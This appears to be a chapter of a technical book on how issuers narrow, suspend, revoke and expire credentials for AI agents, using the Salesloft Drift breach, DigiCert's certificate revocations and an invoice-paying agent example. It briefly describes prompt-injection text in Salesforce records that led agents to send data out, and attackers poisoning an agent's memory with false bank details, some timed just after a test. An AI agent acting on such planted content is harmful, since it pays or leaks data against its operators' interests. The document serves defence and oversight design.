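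The 2025 breach of Salesloft Drift was a more ordinary theft. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, and the companies using it had given it access tokens for their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that from March to June, intruders had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft, Drift's owner, kept its code. They then got into Drift's systems at Amazon and took the companies' tokens at some point before 8 August. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft was still withholding key details of the intrusion.

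*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the breach (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the misuse of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that, in its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens.

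Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk, but the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August. Google confirmed this only on 28 August, when it revoked those tokens too. An issuer that finds one stolen credential should assume that the thief took the others stored with it.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, published a timeline to the second. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent several days exploring its contents. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the token on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens, which it replaced.

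Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, treats the breach as a failure of revocation across more than 700 organisations, and blames the lack of any shared way to spread the news. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. The three-day delay before Cloudflare heard about the breach was a real failure, because Cloudflare could have started replacing its 104 tokens sooner. But noticing the intruder's first visits would have prevented the known thefts from Salesforce. Instant revocation across all 700 organisations on 20 August would have been too late to prevent any of them, because the thieves' last known use of the Salesforce tokens came two days before anyone revoked them.

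### A stolen credential or a changed agent

Once Salesloft had shut the thieves out, customers could safely reconnect the Drift chatbot with new tokens, because its behaviour had not changed. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce restored its link with Salesloft on 7 September. If an agent's own behaviour has changed, a new token restores its access without correcting that behaviour.

The two problems also leave different traces. Cloudflare found logins from unfamiliar network addresses and from software that the chatbot did not use, including a tool that searches for passwords. If the chatbot itself had started copying support cases, its requests would have come from its usual servers in its usual format. Monitoring for unfamiliar machines would have missed this, because only the content of the requests would have been unusual.

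An investigator should begin by finding out who is using the credential. This may take time, and some cases involve both an intruder and the genuine agent. For example, an intruder may plant false bank details in an agent's memory, which the agent then acts on using its own token. For revocation, this counts as a changed agent, since replacing the token will not remove the false details.

### Why issuers hesitate

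Companies that issue certificates for software and websites have had to decide when to revoke them for decades. A software publisher signs its programs with a certificate so that Windows can check who made them. Criminals steal these certificates, or get them under false names, and use them to sign malware. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found delays both in discovering the abused certificates and in revoking them.

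They also found a mistake that issuers of agents' credentials could easily repeat. An issuer that revokes a signing certificate chooses the date from which the revocation counts. Windows still trusts programs timestamped before that date, so that a publisher's old, harmless software keeps working. If the issuer sets the date too late, Windows also trusts malware signed before it. The company behind the invoice agent has a similar choice on day 36. If it dates the withdrawal of the attestation from that day, nobody has a reason to recheck the payments made since day 20. It should use the date of the change or, if it does not know that date, the last day for which it has good evidence that the agent was sound.

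In July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest issuers of website certificates, had difficulty revoking certificates on a deadline. Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert checks that the customer controls the web domain, sometimes by having the customer publish a random value in the domain's records. DigiCert had left out an underscore that should have come before the value, as it explained in a notice to customers (DigiCert, 2024). According to ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, the error affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers. Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke all the affected certificates within 24 hours.

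According to the company's incident report, Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), DigiCert warned customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July and counted the 24 hours from then. The next morning it learned that a customer had gone to court to stop the revocation. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024) identifies the customer as Alegeus, a healthcare financial technology company, which feared that its clients would lose access. At about 19:00 the court issued a temporary order against revocation. Less than an hour later DigiCert gave all the affected customers until 3 August, and it revoked the website certificates that day.

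DigiCert had planned to refuse every request for more time, so it had no rules for judging them. After it made an exception for one customer, many others reported exceptional circumstances. Within two days, staff were overwhelmed by reviewing their reasons, and DigiCert stopped trying to separate the urgent cases from the rest. The most common reason was "not enough time". Some customers had thought the warning email was fraudulent, and most still replaced their certificates by hand.

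Some of the need for more time was genuine. DigiCert said in a status update that some customers running critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting service, and CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned of temporary disruptions. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that the team had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. One critic argued in the public discussion of the report that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but cut off services that people depended on, over a paperwork fault that did not mean a criminal held any of the certificates.

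An issuer also has reason to hesitate because revocation immediately hurts a paying customer, who knows whom to blame, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and usually falls on someone else. A company that issues credentials to agents will feel the same pressure when a customer's agent handles payroll or hospital bookings, and it will decide better if it has written its revocation rules before the first complaint arrives.

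### When to narrow, suspend or revoke

Those rules can start from a comparison of two mistakes. Let q be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the agent has changed for the worse. Let L be the loss it would cause during an investigation if it has, and F the cost of halting it if it has not. Suspending the agent is cheaper on average when

q × L > (1 − q) × F

which is the same as q > F / (F + L).

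Suppose halting the invoice agent for a day costs $2,000 in late fees and staff time, and each wrong payment loses $500. A changed agent makes about 14 wrong payments a day, so L is about $7,200 for a one-day investigation. The company should suspend the agent once it thinks a harmful change is more than about 22% likely. This is far below the certainty that OpenAI seems to have wanted before it emailed Services Australia.

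If the agent goes wrong once every four years and the CUSUM detector catches it each time, about 39% of alarms at the higher threshold are genuine, which is enough to justify a suspension. At the lower threshold, only 19% are genuine, which is not quite enough.

The company could also take a milder step, such as letting the agent carry on but having an employee approve each payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. If that costs $200 a day and prevents nine-tenths of the loss, it is worth doing at a probability of 3%. The lower threshold now looks attractive, because over four years it produces about three more false alarms, which cost $600 in all, but catches the one real change two days sooner, which saves about $14,400. These figures are invented, but in general a company can afford to act on weaker evidence when its first response is cheap.

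Researchers found that hostile text in customer records could trick Salesforce's agents into sending data to outsiders. Kolhe describes how Salesforce then similarly narrowed the agents' access, allowing them to send output only to approved web addresses.

Narrowing works badly when the worst harm takes only minutes. The thief at Cloudflare needed about three minutes, and no investigation would have finished in that time. For such fast actions, like copying every customer record or emptying an account, the gateway needs a fixed limit that applies before anyone suspects anything.

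Revocation can wait for stronger evidence if the agent is already suspended, because it can do no more harm through the gateway while the investigator takes the time to decide correctly. Stolen credentials are an exception, because replacing a token takes little effort if the operator has automated it, and the genuine agent can be back at work within minutes.

| Evidence | Response | Who orders it |
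|---|---|---|
| Alarm from a detector, cause unknown | Narrow the agent's access | Gateway, automatically |
| A confirmed harmful act, or a changed configuration hash | Suspend the agent | Gateway's owner or the agent's operator |
| Signs that someone else is using the credential | Revoke it and issue a new one to the genuine agent | Issuer |
| A confirmed change in the agent's behaviour | Withdraw the attestation and stop issuing tokens | Tester and issuer |

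Many people have a legitimate interest in stopping an agent. Surapani and colleagues describe layers of authority over it, starting with the user and the operator, and want people to be able to intervene while it is running and contest the outcome afterwards. In Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, similarly asks that every action trace back to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. It makes sense to let many people pause an agent but only a few revoke its credentials, because if any complaint could trigger a revocation, a competitor could shut down the invoice agent with a false report.

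Someone also has to be on duty to receive the evidence. The email about Medicare went unread for a day and a half, and the invoice agent would have made more than 21,000 calls in that time. Fixed deadlines help, but a payments agent needs one measured in hours, not the days OpenAI has since allowed itself for publishing reports of misbehaviour. According to Information Age, OpenAI's deadlines are six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation.

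A suspension needs a deadline too, or it may drag on because nobody wants to make the final decision. The company could give its investigator three days to clear the invoice agent. If the investigator hasn't cleared it by then, the tester withdraws the attestation, and the agent has to pass a new test before it can pay another invoice.

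## Choosing how long a credential lasts

Unlike revocation, an expiry date works even if nobody has noticed a problem, as long as the issuer is prepared to refuse renewal. But a shorter lifetime means paying for more tests and running more renewals that can fail. The invoice agent's 90 days is a round number, and a company can choose better by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a given lifetime.

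### What a lifetime guarantees

In this section, L is a credential's lifetime in days, and q is the probability that a renewal check catches a harmful change that has already happened. Suppose first that q is 1, so the check catches every such change. A change then goes undetected for almost L days if it happens just after a renewal, almost no time if it happens just before the next one, and L/2 days on average. For a 90-day attestation, the average is 45 days and the maximum is 90.

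If the check can miss a change, the agent gets another full lifetime each time it does. The issuer needs 1/q checks on average to catch the change, so the average number of misses is 1/q − 1, and

average exposure = L/2 + L(1/q − 1) = L(1/q − 1/2)

If the check catches half of all changes, the average is 1.5 L, or 135 days for the 90-day attestation. If it catches one in ten, the average is 855 days. There is no longer a maximum, because any number of checks in a row can miss a change.

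When an ordinary credential is renewed, the issuer usually checks only that the agent still has its secret key. An agent whose behaviour has changed still has its key, so for this purpose q is zero and the average exposure has no limit, however short the lifetime.

The formula also assumes that each check is a new chance to catch the change. This is false if, for example, the tester always uses a fresh copy of the agent without the working agent's memory. A q of 0.5 may then mean that the test always catches half of the possible changes and misses the rest every time, however short the credential's lifetime. The tester can reduce this problem by varying the test, for example by examining recent payments at one renewal and how the agent handles a hostile invoice at the next.

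A credential with a long lifetime adds little protection beyond ordinary monitoring. In the worked example, the company takes about 16 days to notice a change and stop the agent. A 90-day attestation shortens that exposure only if the change comes in the attestation's last 16 days, which happens less than a fifth of the time. Even with a perfect test at renewal, it reduces the average exposure only from 16 days to 14.6. A three-day attestation would reduce it to a day and a half.

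### The cheapest interval between tests

Shorter lifetimes cost money because somebody has to run the tests. Let c be the cost of one test, λ the number of harmful changes per day, and d the loss for each day that a changed agent keeps working. With a perfect test, the company pays c/L a day for testing and expects to lose λ × d × L/2 a day to changes that nobody has yet caught. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, at

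L* = √(2c/(λd))

For example, if a test costs $50, a harmful change occurs once every 1,000 days, and the loss is $10,000 a day, L* is 3.2 days.

| Interval between tests | Tests, per day | Expected loss, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 | $5 | $55 |
| 3.2 days | $16 | $16 | $32 |
| 10 days | $5 | $50 | $55 |
| 30 days | $2 | $150 | $152 |
| 90 days | $1 | $450 | $451 |

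A less reliable test calls for a shorter interval, because each miss leaves a changed agent with a valid credential for another full lifetime. The best interval is L* = √(c/(λd(1/q − 1/2))). If the test catches only half of changes (q = 0.5), the best interval falls to 1.8 days and the total cost rises to about $55 a day.

Nobody knows λ accurately for a new agent, but the best interval varies with the inverse square root of λ, so a large error in λ causes a smaller error in the interval. If harmful changes are four times as common as the company guessed, it will choose an interval twice as long as it should, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum. The best interval also grows with the square root of the test's cost. If the test costs $2,000 because people have to read the results, the best interval rises from 3.2 days to 20. On these figures, 90 days would be the best interval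 only if the test cost $40,500.

An attacker who knows the schedule can plant false bank details an hour after a renewal and have nearly the whole interval before the next test. The average time before a test then becomes L instead of L/2, and the best interval drops to 2.2 days. The issuer can remove this advantage by bringing some tests forward without warning.

The test is needed only for changes that the gateway doesn't catch by other means. If a configuration hash lets the gateway stop half of the harmful changes at the next call, the best interval lengthens from 3.2 days to 4.5.

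If the company's monitoring would reliably let it notice a change and stop the agent in less than L*, it does better to rely on monitoring and skip regular retesting. At $10,000 a day, monitoring that took two days would leave an expected loss of $20 a day, compared with a total of $32 a day under the best testing schedule. The invoice agent's monitoring takes 16 days, which is far too slow to replace those tests. But if each test cost $2,000, the best interval would be 20 days, so regular tests would not be worth the money even with 16-day monitoring, and the company should spend it on having auditors check more payments. The attestation would still need an expiry date, because auditors miss things.

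### Why tokens and attestations need different lifetimes

Renewing an access token takes almost no work, because the issuer only has to check whether it has revoked or suspended the agent and then sign a new token. This check catches every revocation, but it misses changes in behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. The token's lifetime therefore limits how long an agent can keep access after being revoked. Renewing a behavioural attestation takes more work, because the agent has to be tested again. The attestation's lifetime limits how long a change in behaviour can go unnoticed, provided that the test can detect it.

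If each token renewal cost a hundredth of a cent and the other figures stayed the same, the formula would give a token lifetime of about six minutes. This estimate leaves out the cost of failed renewals. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails in a way that halts the invoice agent for a day, which costs $2,000. This adds 20 cents to the average cost of a renewal, 2,000 times the original figure, and raises the best lifetime to nearly five hours. An operator who wants shorter token lifetimes should first make renewal more reliable.

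Cutting the lifetime of the invoice agent's tokens from one hour to five minutes would reduce the number of calls it can make after a revocation from 600 to 50, but would not shorten the 16 days before the revocation. A company that made this change and left the attestation at 90 days could truthfully tell its auditors that its credentials expire every five minutes, but that would not address the 16-day delay.

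| Credential | What the issuer should check at renewal | Lifetime for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity certificate | The agent has its key, and the same company still answers for it | Weeks |
| Access token | Nobody has revoked or suspended the agent, its configuration hash matches, and its attestation is in date | Minutes to an hour or so |
| Behavioural attestation | The agent passes a new test, and an audit of its recent work finds nothing wrong | Days, if the test is cheap |

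The token should also include the date of the agent's test, so that a gateway with a stricter freshness limit than the issuer's can refuse an agent that was tested too long ago, even if its token is new.

### Counting uses instead of hours

If a credential lasts for a fixed time, a fast agent can do more harm with it than a slow one. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a preprint by an employee of the identity company Okta, treats this as the main weakness of expiring credentials. If an agent makes v calls a minute and its token lasts L minutes, it can make up to v × L calls after the issuer revokes the token. In one minute, a person clicking once a second could make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent making 10,000 calls a second could make 600,000.

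Parakhin's alternative is a credential that works for n calls. After that, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent. A revoked agent can therefore make at most n more calls, however fast it works. Parakhin borrows the idea from computer chips, where several processors keep their own copies of the same data and have to fetch a fresh copy at set points.

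Parakhin compared the methods by simulating a sales agent that makes 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revokes the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Lease (a credential that simply expires) | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check-on-use (the status is looked up at intervals) | 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate invalidation | The message takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
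| Use limit | 50 calls | 50 |

The results follow from the settings. A hundred calls a tick for 60 ticks makes 6,000, and a 50-call credential allows 50 calls. Ten runs gave identical numbers because nothing in this scenario was random. A lease of one tick would have allowed 100 calls, and a use limit of 10,000 would have been the worst of the four. The figure for check-on-use is also less reliable than it appears, because Parakhin's formula adds the network delay to the interval between checks, and the calculation uses a delay of one tick although the scenario sets it at five. Using five ticks would give 2,800 calls.

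The use limit did no better than the lease in a second scenario, where ten slower agents at a bank pass work to one another. The agents made an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls with a limit of 60 uses and 29.9 with a lease of 120 ticks, because the leases had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came at tick 100. Immediate invalidation did best, with 14.9. The paper's most striking ratio, a 184-fold advantage over the lease, comes from a third scenario in which the lease lasts 3,000 ticks but the simulation lasts only 300, so the lease could not expire.

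A limit on the number of calls is still useful for fast agents, but it is weak for slow ones. At full speed, the invoice agent would use up a 50-call credential in five minutes. At one call a day, the same credential would last 50 days, and if the agent made no calls, it would never expire. A thief could copy the credential and wait. An issuer should set both limits, so that the credential ends after n calls or L minutes, whichever comes first.

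Who keeps the count also matters. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own remaining calls and requests a new credential when it reaches zero, but a hostile agent need not do this. If the gateway keeps the count, the agent can't cheat, but a company with several gateways has to make them share one total. Otherwise, an agent with a 50-call credential could make 50 calls at each gateway.

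Parakhin acknowledges that a use limit restricts the number of calls, not the damage they do. A hostile agent can pick the 50 most harmful calls available to it. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with 20 permissions could make 1,000 calls. For the invoice agent, a limit on the total amount it can pay before renewal would protect the company better than a limit on calls.

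Allowing fewer uses per credential sends more traffic to the issuer. If every renewal delays the agent for about as long as one call, renewals add 2% to the time its calls take with a 50-use credential and 10% with a 10-use credential. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not have credentials limited only by time. That threshold doesn't come from the simulations, and the bank scenario suggests that the right choice depends on how much of the lease is usually left.

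### A working system with both limits

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system in which each token has an expiry time and a limit on requests. They designed it for agents that contact each other, such as two people's calendar agents arranging a meeting. A central registry, the Provider, lists the agents and who may contact whom.

Suppose that Bob's agent wants to contact Alice's. The exchange goes as follows:

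1. Alice has given the Provider a batch of one-time keys for her agent, and rules that state how many of them each visiting agent may have.
2. Bob's agent asks the Provider for access. If Alice's rules allow it, the Provider hands over a single key and deducts it from the allowance.
3. Bob's agent presents the key to Alice's agent, which creates a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and encrypts it so that only Bob's agent can read it.
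4. Bob's agent attaches the token to each request, and Alice's agent checks the date, the count and whether the token belongs to Bob's agent.
5. When the token reaches either limit, Bob's agent has to go back to the Provider for another key.

Here the receiving agent counts the requests, so a hostile visiting agent can't extend its own allowance. The number of one-time keys also limits renewals. If Alice's rules allow 15 keys and each token is good for ten requests, Bob's agent can make 150 requests before Alice has to raise the allowance. Most systems have no such limit and let an agent renew automatically forever. A person who has to approve the 151st request may notice that something is odd, though a busy person may approve it without checking.

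The overhead is small: creating a token took about one millisecond and checking it about a quarter of a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from the trip to the Provider. With agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider on the west coast of the United States and a limit of ten requests, the system added 0.165 seconds to each task. That was under 0.6% of the time for even the quickest task, which took 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

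With a ten-request limit and the same delay per renewal, the invoice agent running at full speed would renew 1,440 times a day and wait about four minutes in total. With a 50-request limit, it would wait about 48 seconds. Delay is therefore a weak reason to give language-model agents generous limits, although the load on a Provider that serves thousands of them might be a better reason.

Syros and colleagues also tested the system against eight kinds of attack, including expired tokens and tokens taken from another agent, and it blocked seven. The eighth came from a hostile agent with a valid token of its own, which could act freely until it reached one of the limits. At renewal the Provider checks the contact rules and the remaining keys but not the agent's behaviour, so somebody still has to notice the abuse and block the agent.

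### Shorter lifetimes on the web

Website certificates are the largest trial of shorter lifetimes so far. A browser uses one to check that it has reached the real owner of a web address. Certificate companies and browser makers set the rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum, and in April 2025 they voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate companies in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

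The ballot's reasoning applies almost unchanged to agents. A certificate describes the facts at the time the company issued it, and that description becomes less reliable with time. Revocation depends on several parties acting promptly, and they often don't, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

The Forum also limited how long a certificate company may reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a web address. Short lifetimes alone would not prevent a new certificate from relying on an old check. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stale TLS Certificates* that such a certificate can be out of date from the moment of issue. The evidence can be as old as the reuse period plus the certificate's lifetime, and the Forum is cutting both. Helme, who writes about web security, gives the dates for the lifetime cuts.

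| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check | Greatest age of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The 200-day limit on reuse is now in force (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, plans to go further by cutting its reuse period from 30 days to seven hours by 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). The invoice agent's credentials follow the old pattern, in which a one-hour token relies on a test that may be 90 days old. Cutting the token to five minutes would reduce the evidence's maximum age by less than 0.1%.

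Ma and colleagues measured how much a shorter lifetime might help. They compared about five billion certificates with records of stolen keys, of web addresses that had changed owners, and of websites that had left a hosting company that managed their certificates. In each case an outsider held a working certificate for somebody else's site. Over three months in 2022, about 695,000 domains moved away from Cloudflare's managed service while Cloudflare still had valid certificates for them. Similarly, when a company changes its supplier of AI agents, the old supplier could still be able to log in.

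The researchers then simulated a 90-day maximum certificate lifetime. Their introduction gives an "optimistic" estimate of 42–70% fewer out-of-date certificates and 29–67% fewer days of exposure, depending on the cause. Their abstract instead gives a 75% fall in outsiders' access to valid keys, which the Internet Society's *Update Your Website Key to Reduce Website Impersonation* repeats as "up to 75%". If exposure shrank in proportion to the lifetime, a cut from 398 days to 90 would remove 77% of it. The lower estimates are more believable, partly because many websites already used 90-day certificates and would gain nothing from the limit.

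The study counted opportunities for misuse, not attacks. To exploit an out-of-date website certificate, an outsider also has to divert visitors to a false site. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) reports daily checks of servers whose web addresses had lapsed, in which about a third of the leftover certificates were still in use 60 days or more later. Where a new owner had registered the address, the old server typically kept presenting its certificate for another 49 days. An agent with an out-of-date attestation is more dangerous than either kind of certificate because it is already connected to the bank and doesn't need to divert anyone.

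Some issuers offer much shorter lifetimes. Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has been able to request a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen key could otherwise be useful for up to 90 days. Let's Encrypt requires the six-day lifetime for certificates that cover a numerical internet address instead of a name, because such addresses change hands more often. In the formula, λ is higher for these certificates, so L should be lower. An issuer could likewise give shorter-lived attestations to agents that write to their own memory than to agents that start each task afresh.

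Credentials used inside companies have even shorter lifetimes. SPIFFE is a set of standards for identifying programs to one another. SPIRE, the software most often used with it, issues certificates that last one hour by default and replaces them about halfway through, so frequent renewal is already routine for ordinary software. But SPIRE checks only which program is requesting a certificate and where it is running, so it would still renew the certificate of an invoice agent whose memory had been poisoned.

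Web issuers could shorten certificate lifetimes because a machine can check in seconds that a customer still controls a web address. Nobody has an equally quick and decisive check of an agent's behaviour. The web's experience is therefore good evidence that companies can renew identity certificates and tokens very often, but it doesn't show how often they can feasibly retest an agent.

### When renewal fails

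Every expiry date is also a deadline for the operator to renew the credential. In February 2021, some users of Google Voice, an internet telephone service, could not make or receive calls for more than four hours. Google explained that a fault in updating its certificate settings had let an active certificate expire. Google had more engineers and better automation than almost any company that will run an invoice agent.

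Operators must renew credentials more often when lifetimes are shorter. Akamai, which sells certificate management services, estimates that moving from yearly to 47-day certificates means nine times as much work, and says that tracking them manually is certain to cause outages. The estimate is close to the ratio of the two lifetimes (398 days to 47, or about 8.5), but automated renewal removes most of that work.

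Automated renewal can fail when certificate lifetimes are shortened. Let's Encrypt warns about scripts that renew every 60 days. Such a script works with a 90-day certificate, but with a 45-day one it leaves the website without a valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60, even if the script has worked for years and the operator has changed nothing. Let's Encrypt recommends that operators renew about two-thirds of the way through the lifetime, use software that can get the renewal time from the issuer, and set an alarm for any renewal that doesn't happen on time.

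Renewing at two-thirds leaves the last third for repairs:

| Lifetime | Time left to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days |
| 45 days | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 53 hours |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 seconds |

If an agent can keep working for 53 hours after the login server fails, an engineer can deal with the problem after a night's sleep, but a failure on a Friday evening may still stop the agent before Monday. If it can keep working for only 20 minutes, no one is likely to help in time, and any longer outage will stop the agent. A company that wants five-minute tokens needs at least two login servers and software that switches between them.

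For such reasons, most websites have been slow to adopt shorter-lived certificates. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. McPherrin writes that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because many customers have not fully automated renewal.

The agent's software should distinguish between an issuer that refuses to renew a credential and one that doesn't answer. After a refusal, the agent has to stop. If the issuer doesn't answer, the operator may decide in advance to allow a short grace period for harmless calls, such as reading invoices, but not for payments. Any grace period adds its full length to the maximum exposure, so the operator should count it as part of the credential's lifetime.

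### Agents that run for weeks

Short lifetimes seem poorly suited to long-running agents. An agent that spends three weeks reconciling a year of accounts can't finish on a one-hour token, and the token's expiry could leave the work half done. A company might conclude that the credential should last as long as the task.

But the agent doesn't have to stop when its credential changes. Its software can fetch a new token in the background before the old one expires, as web servers do with certificates. Over three weeks, the accounts agent would use 504 one-hour tokens, and the issuer could refuse any of the renewals. It would have no such chance with a single three-week token. The longest tasks are a poor place to drop these checks, because they are where an agent builds up the most notes and has the most time to go wrong.

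The new test can run in the background too. The tester copies the agent and its current memory, disconnects the copy from the real bank, and tests it. If the copy passes, the tester renews the attestation and the original never pauses. If the copy fails, the company finds out in the middle of the task instead of three weeks later.

The objection is stronger in some situations. An agent may prepare a payment on Monday for the bank to make on Friday. If it stores Monday's token with the payment, the token will have expired by Friday. The agent can avoid this by storing only the instruction and getting a token on Friday, when the issuer can also check that nobody has suspended the agent. A robot on a ship with no connection can't renew its credential, so its operator has to issue one that lasts the whole voyage, and should narrow the permissions to compensate.

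Expiry is harder to handle in the middle of a linked series of actions. Suppose the agent has marked an invoice as paid and its token expires before it sends the money. To avoid this, the software can check before each payment whether the token has enough time left, and renew it if not. If the issuer refuses to renew it, the agent stops between payments rather than partway through one. The company still needs a person to take over the unfinished work, as it would after any revocation.

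Some long tasks have natural points at which to issue a new credential. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, describes agents that plan a holiday. Their first tokens let them hold flights and hotel rooms but not pay. Once the traveller approves the plan, the coordinating agent revokes those tokens and issues others that allow payment up to a stated amount. An agent that goes wrong during planning cannot spend money, because agents can pay only after a person approves the plan.

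An operator can combine such stages with time limits. The accounts agent could get permission to read the ledgers for the first two weeks, with tokens that expire after an hour and a new test every few days. It would get permission to correct entries only after an accountant had reviewed its findings. If the accountant is on holiday, the agent has to wait, but the delay will usually be worthwhile for an agent with access to a year of accounts.

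## Choosing how verifiers learn of a revocation

Whatever lifetime an issuer chooses for its credentials, it also needs a way to tell verifiers which ones it has revoked.

Suppose the company behind the invoice agent grows to 1,000 agents, each making 10 calls a minute through one of 40 gateways, and revokes two credentials on an average day. The gateways can download a list of revoked credentials, they can ask the issuer about each credential when an agent presents it, or the issuer can send every gateway a message after each revocation. The best choice depends on how much delay the company can accept, who may learn what the agents are doing, and what should happen when the network fails.

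### Downloading a list

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that the issuer has revoked. It also includes the time it was issued and the time the next one is due. A verifier downloads the file, checks the signature and keeps a copy, then looks there for the serial number of each certificate it receives. The lookup adds almost no time to a call, and verifiers can keep using their copies for a while if the issuer's server fails. The issuer learns which verifiers download the list but not which certificates they see.

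The drawbacks are that verifiers don't learn of a new revocation until they get the next list, and that a list can grow suddenly. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read a web server's memory, including its private key. Many website owners then revoked their certificates. In *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), Cloudflare reported that its own revocations had increased one issuer's list from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes, and estimated that the extra downloads would add $400,000 to that issuer's monthly bandwidth bill. Issuers of agents' credentials should plan for similar bursts, because one bad update to a popular model or tool could affect thousands of agents on the same day.

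Issuers of verifiable credentials can publish a more compact list. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2025), another World Wide Web Consortium standard, works as follows:

1. The issuer gives each new credential a position in a long string of zeros, and writes that position and the list's web address into the credential.
2. To revoke the credential, the issuer changes the zero at that position to a one, then signs and publishes the new list.
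3. The verifier downloads the list and looks at the position named in the credential.

A list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or much less after compression if most are still zero. The large number of positions protects privacy, because a download doesn't reveal which credential the verifier wanted to check. A company that puts only three agents on its list gives them little of this protection. An issuer can keep a separate list for suspensions, which it can reverse.

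Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that an agent's wallet, a separate program that stores its credentials where the language model can't access them, should check the status list before presenting a credential. This could keep an honest agent from making a pointless request, but the verifier must also check the list itself, since a compromised wallet could skip the check.

A position in a list also lets verifiers recognise the same credential each time they see it. To avoid this, some systems use an accumulator, a single published value computed from the identifiers of all the valid credentials. *SoK*, a survey of digital identity systems (Krul and Ruj, 2024), describes how a holder can prove that its credential is among them without revealing which one. This privacy might matter to a person proving their age. A company that pays invoices usually wants its bank to recognise its agent, so it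 has little reason to use the extra cryptography.

A complete revocation list can be small enough to store in a browser. Firefox does this with CRLite, a system that Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed in 2017. Mozilla's servers collect the issuers' revocation lists and compress them into a lookup table for the browser. A very compact table would normally mistake some valid certificates for revoked ones, but public logs record nearly every website certificate, so the servers can find those mistakes in advance and build in corrections. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes a smaller version of the table. In November 2024 it held the status of more than 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones in 6.7 megabytes, which is less than seven bits for each revoked certificate. Updates covering six hours averaged 26.8 kilobytes. Firefox looks up certificates on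 the user's machine, so the lookup doesn't reveal to anyone else which sites the user visits.

The invoice company could build such a table for its own agents, since it knows every credential it has issued. For 1,000 agents, though, an ordinary list is small enough. Nobody has a complete public record of other companies' agents, so a table covering all of them isn't possible yet.

### Asking the issuer

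The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier check the status of one certificate at a time. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, and the issuer's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". OAuth's token introspection is the equivalent for access tokens.

A verifier that asks whether a credential has been revoked can get an outdated answer. Issuers of website certificates usually signed their OCSP answers in advance, and an answer could stay valid for days. A login server that looks up each token in its own database can give the gateway a current answer, but that answer can become outdated if the gateway stores it for later calls.

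The web was the heaviest user of OCSP but has largely given it up. Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion requests a month at the peak, or more than 140,000 a second, according to its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025). From each request, Let's Encrypt could also see which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. It did not deliberately keep this information, but it pointed out that an issuer could keep it by accident or be compelled by a government to collect it.

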